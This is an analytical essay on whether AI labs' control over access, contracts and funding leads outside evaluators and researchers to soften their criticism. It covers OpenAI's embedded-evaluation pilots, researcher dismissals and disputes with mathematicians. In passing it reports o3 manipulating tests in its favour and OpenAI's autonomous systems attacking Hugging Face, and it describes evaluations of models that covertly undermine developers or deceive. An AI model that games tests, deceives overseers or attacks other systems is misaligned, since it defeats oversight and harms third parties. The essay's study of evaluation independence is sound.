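Companies that want to offer stronger protection can adopt a standard safe harbour for AI research instead of writing their own terms. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched it in January 2026. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms, agrees not to sue, and offers to confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else sues. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The statement covers tests for unintended results as well as security flaws, but it doesn't include an appeals process or a promise to restore suspended accounts.

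As of December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have adopted both halves of the proposal. OpenAI has come closest on legal protection. Outsiders still depend mostly on the lab's goodwill, and on whatever appeal it allows, for protection from suspensions.

Some of the most capable systems are out of reach for people with ordinary accounts, whatever the terms say. In September 2026 OpenAI and Google were giving advanced cybersecurity capabilities only to users they had vetted, and neither had published its criteria. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on the law and policy of security research, argues that such lists of approved users shut out independent researchers. Labs have good reasons to restrict tools for breaking into computers, but researchers without access can't check how well a lab has contained the danger. Those whose applications are rejected also can't easily tell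 whether their past criticism counted against them.

### What independent researchers report

In October 2026, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research published survey results in *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*. Among the independent AI researchers who answered, 72% named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work. Among all respondents, 55% said their personal safety was getting worse.

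The first figure is about lack of access. A researcher who can't see how a company built or tested a system may still be willing to criticise it. The 55% may include both actual and feared penalties, but not necessarily from labs. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research describes threats from governments as well as companies, and says that some researchers face deportation, which AI labs cannot order.

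The Coalition announced these results without a sample size, response rate or question wording. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 72% would be about 14 percentage points either way with 40 responses and about four with 400. The previous year's report drew on nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, according to CAAD, a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, but that total included interviews and case studies, so it can't be used as the 2026 sample size. People who had been threatened may also have been more eager to respond, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

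The survey covered Coalition members, who don't take money from large technology companies but can still lose an account or receive a lawyer's letter. Their answers are relevant to those risks but can't show how a lab's grant affects its recipients.

### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

The Coalition also reported that small nonprofits were facing "aggressive subpoenas from big AI labs". A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a party to a lawsuit can send one to people outside it. The best-known examples come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its plan to restructure.

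In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said publicly that a sheriff's deputy had brought him a subpoena from OpenAI at dinner time. He said OpenAI was seeking private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, had filed a brief in the Musk case opposing the restructuring and had backed SB 53, a California AI safety law. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, a watchdog that had criticised the restructuring, described a similarly broad demand.

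Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was defending itself against Musk. Kwon said that Encode had been quick to file in support of Musk and hadn't fully disclosed its funding, which raised fair questions about who was behind it. Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded their organisations. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

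Answering even a baseless subpoena takes a lawyer's time. The two sides dispute whether OpenAI intended the subpoenas as a penalty for criticism. Kwon's explanation fits a question about Musk's money well, but it is harder to reconcile with a request for messages with legislators about a state law.

Calvin stayed quiet about the subpoena for a while because, he said, publicity might have distracted from SB 53. He spoke out just after the governor signed the bill. His silence wasn't self-censorship, because he wasn't avoiding harm to himself or to Encode. Both men went public and kept criticising OpenAI.

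Calvin and Johnston run campaigns whose supporters expect them to confront AI companies, so they had reasons to speak that an academic or a job applicant lacks. The people who write to them privately may be easier to frighten. A student who had complained to Encode about OpenAI while applying for a job at OpenAI would have good reason to worry about who might read the complaint.

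## Evaluators who test models on the labs' terms

Third-party evaluators can't do most of their work unless the company they are judging gives them access, whereas watchdog groups like Encode can criticise a lab without its help. Only a few organisations get to test models before release. Even fewer become embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the lab with access to internal material. The lab decides whether to invite evaluators back, so one that writes a harsh report could lose its access.

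Evaluators want early access because tests of a finished model can miss a great deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, cites a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Apollo says tests of a final version couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

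Suppose an evaluator expects to test twelve more of a lab's models and thinks one harsh paragraph carries a 5% chance of losing access to all of them. The expected loss is 0.6 of a test. That may seem a lot to lose over one paragraph, especially to staff who believe their tests make the public safer. They might soften the report for unselfish reasons, but they would still be censoring themselves. Since so few people see an unreleased model, one or two cautious evaluators can be enough to keep a fault hidden.

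Evaluators also have more to lose by staying silent than most outsiders do. Their reports are useful only if people believe them, and an evaluator that praised a model shortly before a disaster might not regain its credibility. A lab would also find it harder to punish a well-known evaluator than a job applicant. If it dropped METR, for example, journalists would ask why. It could more easily give METR narrower access the next time.

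### What the contracts forbid

When an evaluator leaves something out of a report, readers usually can't tell whether a contract forbade disclosing it or the evaluator chose not to.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators who test models before release. The evaluators may use their work in research publications only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy. Under the agreements, everything an unreleased model produces is confidential, as is anything an evaluator discovers by using it.

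An evaluator that finds that an unreleased OpenAI model lies about its own work can't publish the finding without permission. If OpenAI later releases the model, the evidence no longer comes from a "non-public" model, but the evaluator still needs written approval. If OpenAI never releases the model, the finding stays confidential. One of the excerpts ends most confidentiality duties after two years, though not for trade secrets. The excerpts come from more than one agreement, so that limit may not apply to every evaluator.

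The terms of the agreement were also confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause couldn't tell readers what it had agreed to withhold, so they couldn't distinguish a report with a missing paragraph from a complete one. OpenAI gave readers some idea of what to watch for by publishing the excerpts itself.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had already accepted such a clause when it built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, with money from OpenAI. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying or that it could see much of the material. Tamay Besiroglu, then a senior member of Epoch's staff, said that the contract had prevented an earlier disclosure and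 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

Epoch stayed silent because of a contract, not self-censorship, but it had chosen to sign that contract. An evaluator that badly wants access or money may accept a clause it dislikes, and its dependence then affects what the public hears before anyone starts writing the report.

### What OpenAI promised and what it offered

In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier labs called for slower development of the most capable models, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

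Ten days later, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments. Under these principles, assessors should have enough access to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles also give labs time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. OpenAI wants assessors to examine its "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors can then ask whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case, so the assessment can cover the company's conduct as well as its models.

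On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and staff | Two reports, subject to redaction requests |
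| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI has checked for confidential material |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, subject to redaction requests, with no results on internal-only models |
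| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of this amounts to an employee's access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-level" or even "employee-like". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but pointed out that OpenAI had described the pilots as meeting its commitments under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

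Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

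Anthropic's pledge has also led to some outside work, beginning with Accenture. In November, METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to develop new models faster. According to NPR, the report raised concern that the leading companies were getting close to using AI to build more powerful AI without people.

### Payment, staff and redactions

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and desks. This protects Transluce better than a fee would, because Transluce doesn't need OpenAI's money to pay salaries, but it still can't do the assessment without the computing and access OpenAI provides. In 2025 OpenAI offered payment to all its outside assessors, some of whom declined, and said that payment never depended on the results. That promise rules out paying only for favorable results, but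 an evaluator may still worry about whether the lab will hire it again.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on the pilot, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Past criticism of OpenAI isn't on that list, but OpenAI decides what counts as a conflict. An evaluator that wanted to avoid an argument might leave its most outspoken employee off the team without being asked, and then neither organisation would have to explain a rejection.

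Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, are similar but more explicit. They let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

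That clause gives Apollo a reason to refuse a request plainly meant to avoid embarrassment. It is less useful when a document is both confidential and embarrassing, as internal records of a failed safety test would usually be. OpenAI could then legitimately ask Apollo to remove the evidence, leaving Apollo with a conclusion it couldn't support in public.

The evaluators say OpenAI requests redactions to the reports, whereas NPR describes the company as redacting them itself before publication. If Transluce objects, it can go to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It can also take a concern straight to the committee. Transluce considers the committee independent. The committee is separate from the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is part of OpenAI's structure,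 so no outside party settles the dispute.

The restriction on internal-only models is firmer, because Transluce has agreed not to publish any results about them. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive behaviour in released models but only 40% in an internal one (invented figures). The public report could include the 90% but not the 40%, and readers might think the tests work well. The committee will receive an unredacted version, so people with authority over OpenAI would learn of the problem, but regulators, customers and other researchers would not.

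Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it establishes the point independently or the company formally states that it is true. If OpenAI refuses to provide a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Companies have a fair reason for such a rule, since an employee may be wrong or may pass on gossip. But some kinds of misconduct leave few records. If an engineer told Apollo about a manager's unwritten decision to skip a safety test, OpenAI would have to confirm the accusation against itself before Apollo could publish it.

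OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an overseer and the company it oversees. An evaluator's employee who hopes to join OpenAI has much the same conflict as the credit analysts who rated their future employers, and may have spent months sitting near the people who would hire them.

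Companies that evaluate models can have this kind of conflict too, and Goodfire is one example. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Its refusal suggests it values its independence. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks its work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, since the main readers of its findings are OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent check.

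The biggest improvement over the 2025 excerpts is that evaluators can describe the restrictions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo Research's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Readers should be able to see where a contract caused a gap in these reports.

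They still won't be able to see what an evaluator chose to leave out. Comparing Transluce's public report with the committee's version would reveal the redactions, but an evaluator worried about future access would be careful in both, because OpenAI's board members will read the unredacted one. Transluce may be finishing its report while it negotiates for the broader access it wants. The pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a larger assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

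### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks, Apollo used its right to speak. In early December, Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Chen as saying that OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued.

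OpenAI's published description of the pilot partly supports both sides. OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models and training records for the first stage, and the company could argue that even a narrow selection meets that promise. But it also listed four claims for Apollo to assess, about training, safety tests, internal use, and whether people could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. One part of one model's training can't provide enough evidence to judge all four. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was too limited for the claims and fell short of what OpenAI had announced.

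EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. If so, Apollo openly accepted weaker terms than it thought necessary, presumably because some access was better than none.

Apollo clearly wasn't too frightened to complain, since it publicly accused OpenAI of offering too little access while still depending on the company for the rest of a four-month project. But Apollo needed wider access to do the job it had announced, so the complaint served its own interests as well as the public's. A finding that OpenAI had misled the public about a safety test would bring Apollo much less direct benefit and would probably anger the company more.

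If Apollo gets wider access, other evaluators will have evidence that complaining works. If OpenAI ends the pilot early or doesn't renew it, they will have reason to think complaining is riskier than they had assumed, even if the company gives a different explanation. So far they have seen a senior executive publicly rebuke an evaluator for trying to influence a decision. Apollo's staff are still negotiating with OpenAI.

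### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Part of the dispute was about how one of them had dealt with METR, an outside evaluator.

The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both accounts of the firings in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

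The researchers rejected this explanation and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

According to NPR, Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for two outside evaluators during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which METR examined in August. Someone in that job has to give evaluators enough information to do their work without disclosing anything the company has told staff to protect. OpenAI and Korbak could agree that he talked to METR about the attack but disagree about whether he told it too much.

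The three also said they worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the company announced the pilots, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. He was right about the gap, since the pilots fall well short of employee-like access, but that doesn't establish why OpenAI fired him.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers shows the danger of relying on labs to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, and so sees many of the disputes between companies and their employees. The argument doesn't depend entirely on the researchers' account, because even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them, it investigated the matter itself, decided who was at fault and chose how much to tell the public.

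For outside evaluators, the main lesson is that employees have a reason to answer only the questions they are asked, whichever account is correct. If OpenAI's is, employees have learned that the company will enforce its information rules strictly, and they don't always know exactly where the limits are. If Korbak's is, an employee can lose a job for being too helpful to an evaluator.

The rules for Apollo's pilot could make this worse. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. But someone who wants to report a skipped safety test may not want the company to know about the conversation beforehand, especially two months after the dismissals. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Fewer frank conversations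 would therefore weaken the reports, even if the evaluators published everything they knew.

An evaluator might also leave out a detail to avoid identifying an employee who had helped. That would be ordinary confidentiality rather than self-censorship, but the public would still not get the information.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have punished METR. It included METR in the pilots just over five weeks after the dismissals, and the two organisations had provisionally agreed on another assessment, of how OpenAI monitors its models. Evaluators can reasonably conclude that they won't automatically lose access for being part of such a dispute, but they have less reason to think that the people inside the company who help them are safe.

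### Two tests of independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Readers will be able to see, for example, that OpenAI approved the staff and could request redactions, and can then decide how much to trust the report.

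METR checks for conflicts of interest among its own staff by listing every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment, along with how each person contributed. It then asks whether publishing the list would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". Suppose a report on OpenAI had a lead author who was married to an OpenAI executive. Most readers would trust the report less if they knew, so the conflict matters even if the author is fair.

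METR's test sensibly doesn't require proof of bias, which is very hard to get. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to judge what a reasonable outsider would think. People who have worked in AI safety for years and have friends at several labs may have forgotten how those friendships look to everyone else.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed company ties in social media research, applies METR's test to the whole field of AI evaluation and thinks the field fails. His blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), responded to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum that said labs should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators.

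Bak-Coleman traced the money and staff of the forum's members. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of which are linked to effective altruism. The charities help set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, one of the organisations he discusses, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity that funds AI projects. A board member and former chief operating officer of METR had also been a founding adviser to Transluce.

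Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to one in the oil industry. If people with stakes in BP and Shell funded a charity, and the charity funded a group that inspected oil companies, few people would call the inspectors independent. He expects evaluators to answer that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold their shares. He thinks these answers miss the point, because he is criticising the structure, which the public has to be able to trust, rather than any person's honesty.

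Some of the evaluators' rules answer part of this criticism. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for the pilot, and METR requires staff to consider their conflicts of interest before an assessment. But these rules cover payments from the company under review and individual employees' interests, not a funder who supports many evaluators and also has a stake in a lab.

The oil comparison is weaker in one respect. Many donors fund AI evaluation because they think AI could be catastrophically dangerous, so an evaluator that wants to please them might exaggerate a danger rather than hide it. An investor in one lab could even benefit from a harsh report on a rival. Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist, but he doesn't show or claim that they have made any report milder.

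His criticism is more convincing as an argument about selection. If the same few charities pay for most evaluators, and many of the staff come from the labs or the same movement, evaluators will tend to agree about which questions matter. The four OpenAI pilots are mostly about whether models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them. Those are serious questions, but someone who cared more about a lab's lobbying or its treatment of workers would probably not have joined one of these organisations. That person's views could therefore be missing from the reports without any self-censorship.

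An evaluator could also pass both tests by publishing every condition it worked under and having no conflicted staff, yet still tone down its conclusion because it wanted to test the next model. METR's test comes closer to catching this if readers also treat the hope of future access as a conflict, but every evaluator has that hope, so the test couldn't distinguish those that censor themselves from those that don't. Paying evaluators from a common pool and assigning them at random would reduce the pressure more directly.

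### What evaluators have published so far

In April 2025, long before the pilots, METR said publicly that it had been given relatively little time to test two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

OpenAI went on working with METR. It cites METR's report on GPT-5, released later that year, as an example of outside work that it reviewed and approved. When it chose testers for its next major model, OpenAI could easily have dropped METR for complaining in public. This is some of the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a lab and keep its access, though METR is unusually well known and a smaller organisation might not get the same treatment.

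METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how company review can work when the evaluator is open about it. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public version.

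Readers of that report know that the companies had a say in which facts appeared and can treat a missing detail with suspicion, but they can't tell how many details are missing. If METR asked to disclose 50 facts and the companies approved 45, the other five could be trade secrets or the most alarming facts in the private reports. METR could publish the number of refusals without revealing what the companies withheld, much as Transluce plans to list the access that OpenAI declines to grant.

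METR's November report on Anthropic is a better test of whether an evaluator will publish something that could hurt a lab. NPR reports that the METR report prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that build other AI systems. A company racing to build better models has many reasons to avoid such attention. But a report that Anthropic's AI is speeding up the company's research is also evidence to investors and customers that the technology works.

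OpenAI had more reason to be embarrassed by the subject of the Hugging Face investigation, since its own systems had attacked another company. But the attack was already public, and OpenAI would have looked worse if it had refused to let outsiders investigate. An evaluator that discovers an unknown fault in an unreleased model is in a much weaker position. The lab may be the only other party that knows, the contract may forbid publication, and no journalist will be expecting a report.

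## Whether open criticism disproves the claim of silence

Academics often criticise AI labs in public, and many of these critics use the labs' models or work with their staff. Their criticism disproves the claim that nobody who depends on a lab dares to criticise one. But dependence could still make people criticise labs less than they otherwise would. Whether these critics are evidence against that weaker claim depends on who they are, what they needed from the lab and what they said about it.

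### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies use their subject. One of the winners, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories argue that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a means to understanding. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit for earlier work.

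The declaration names no company and describes no incident, though the medallists published it three days after OpenAI announced a solution to one of the most famous problems of all. It doesn't list the signatories' ties to labs, so it is hard to tell how much most of them risked by signing.

Tao did have ties to OpenAI. In late May he appeared in a company video praising its products' potential for research, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by September he had mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement". Tao wrote that companies were racing to build powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society". His criticism was blunter than the declaration, and no report suggests that he lost anything by it.

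The same month, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society sent a separate letter to its president about the danger AI might pose to humanity. In a note introducing *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), Tao said he supported the letter but wasn't eligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry. Excluding people who have worked with the industry makes the letter more credible, but anyone counting signatures would miss a critic who was willing to speak publicly.

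Medallists who didn't sign the declaration may have had reasons other than fear. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge gave his in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of its Pro models, but had never paid him. He agreed that mathematics faced a crisis, but he thought the declaration implied that mathematicians should care most about understanding, when many of them, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems. He had made the same point in an essay about 25 years earlier, before OpenAI existed, so the idea can't have come from the company's favours.

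Junior mathematicians signed too. Naomi Sweeting, an assistant professor at MIT and an early signatory, told Howlett that the relationship between mathematics and AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted". The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) had called for action on the problems AI creates for research. More than 4,400 people have signed it, and its *Signatories* page lists postdocs and a graduate student.

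This is good evidence that young mathematicians will put their names to general criticism of AI companies. However, signing is much safer than being the only person to accuse a lab of something, because a company can't cut off 7,000 people and has little reason to look up any one of them.

### Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, did make accusations about one company's conduct. He had been studying whether the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning they predict infinite speeds. He worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, though both treated the project as a private collaboration. By 15 August they had a result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. On 8 September OpenAI announced one for the harder Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction.

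Buckmaster depended on OpenAI mainly as a customer. He paid for his group's AI tools from his own research funds, including "a large bill to OpenAI", and also used Anthropic's Claude. He had once had a formal collaboration with Google DeepMind. OpenAI could have closed his account, but it wasn't paying his salary or his students. When he wrote to the company on 3 September about rumours of his work, a mathematician there offered him computing power.

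In his public statement, Buckmaster described two calls on 6 September with OpenAI staff, including Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the company's model needed "very little human input". According to Buckmaster, the calls revealed that a whole team had been working on the problem and had started only after information about his project reached OpenAI. He also wrote that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. When Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

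Bubeck disputes much of this. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he says that he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, and that they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which he thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't author. He says he asked why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations, and he apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words". Sam Altman said the OpenAI team had acted with integrity.

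The two sides also disagreed about data. Buckmaster had put his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and wanted to know whether the company had trained its model on them. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its AI agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It added that it couldn't rule out that anonymised usage data had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*. Buckmaster wrote that he wasn't accusing anyone and didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data. He called for an independent investigation, as Live Science reports in *'Why would you ruin your career?'*

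Buckmaster, a user of OpenAI's tools, had therefore challenged the company's account of its behaviour under his own name. The known consequence was a public argument with powerful people. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said he was disappointed by them. There is no report that Buckmaster lost his account or any funding.

But Buckmaster also had an unusually strong reason to speak, because if he stayed silent he might lose credit for some of the most important work of his career. In the earlier formula, B was large, and most of the benefit went to him. A doctoral student who discovers that a lab misdescribed a safety test would gain much less by saying so.

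The career remark could also make other people more cautious. Even on Bubeck's account, a senior figure at a lab suggested to an academic that public accusations could damage his career. A student who hears about this may raise their estimate of the chance of a penalty (p), whatever Bubeck meant. The apology should lower that estimate, though probably not all the way back.

After OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to respond to a rumour, Tao warned that mathematicians might stop sharing promising ideas. They would be hiding research rather than criticism, so this wouldn't be self-censorship in the sense used here.

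### Mestre's comments on Anthropic

Of these critics, Mario Rodríguez Mestre is the most useful for judging the position of junior researchers. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work (Hunt 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

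Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that his claim rests on his doctoral work, so he is probably much less established than Buckmaster or Tao. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports that his team used Claude and had been sharing research with it. Public reports don't make clear whether the team paid for Claude or got it free, which greatly affects how much Anthropic could have taken away.

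Mestre mildly challenged Anthropic's description of its own work. He didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them. No penalty against Mestre has come to light.

But Mestre, like Buckmaster, was defending his own discovery, so neither case is much evidence about people who find something wrong at a lab and have no personal claim to protect.

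### The critics nobody can count

Tenure and fame make criticism safer. A Fields medallist can lose access to a model and still have a job, an audience and offers from other labs. Most of the people described in earlier sections have much less protection. Mathematicians also don't usually need a lab's permission to do their work, whereas third-party evaluators do.

Buckmaster also had a close collaborator at OpenAI's main rival. There is no sign that this influenced what he said, but a researcher with friends at one lab can generally criticise another at less risk. Rivalry between labs helps the public when one lab behaves badly, but it helps less against a practice that all the labs share, because no rival gains from exposing it. A critic's ties to a rival also give a lab a way to discount the criticism. Bubeck, for example, said he felt he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Mestre's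 criticism is harder to discount this way because he criticised the lab whose model his team was using.

Most of the 7,000 signatures endorse criticism of AI companies in general, and earlier sections gave reasons to think that such criticism carries little professional risk. Königs argues that philosophers may even advance their careers with it. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told AFP that the labs were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment. His criticism is harsh, but it applies to all the labs, and no particular lab has to answer it. Buckmaster's statement, by contrast, gave dates, names and quotations, and OpenAI's chief executive responded to the dispute himself.

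The number of critics who spoke openly doesn't show how many others kept quiet. Suppose 20 academics publicly accuse labs of misconduct in a year. If 25 academics had accusations to make, 20% of them stayed silent, but if 200 did, 90% stayed silent.

Knowing who the critics are helps a little. Suppose the 200 were 30 senior academics, half of whom spoke, and 170 junior ones, of whom 3% spoke. There would then be 15 senior critics and about five junior ones. If fear silenced most junior people, famous professors would therefore dominate a list of critics. But they would also dominate it if senior people discovered more faults, or if journalists preferred to quote them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to find the people who knew of a fault and ask them, as in the missing survey.

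### Why a lab might leave its critics alone

A lab has good reasons not to punish critics, the most obvious being bad publicity. When OpenAI solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the company had then closed Buckmaster's account, it would have given reporters another story and made his version of the credit dispute more believable.

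Labs also compete for staff. *AI in mathematics 2026* (kubuondr, 2026) reports that one of the 2026 Fields medallists left academia for OpenAI on the day he received the prize. A company that wants to hire people like him has a strong reason to avoid a reputation for bullying mathematicians. Critics are often customers too, and a professor who loses access to one lab's model can take a large amount of spending to its competitor.

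Finally, a lab benefits from learning about faults early, since a researcher who reports a broken safeguard may save it from a disaster. As with job applicants, this helps people who report fixable flaws more than those who accuse the lab of breaking a promise.

These reasons protect well-known critics better than unknown ones. The press doesn't report it when a lab turns down a student's job application or doesn't renew a small grant. Even if tolerating criticism is in a company's interest, individual employees may not tolerate it. In a heated call, someone asked Buckmaster why he would ruin his career, though asking this was plainly not in OpenAI's interest. A hiring manager with a grudge could do more damage, and it would be harder to detect.

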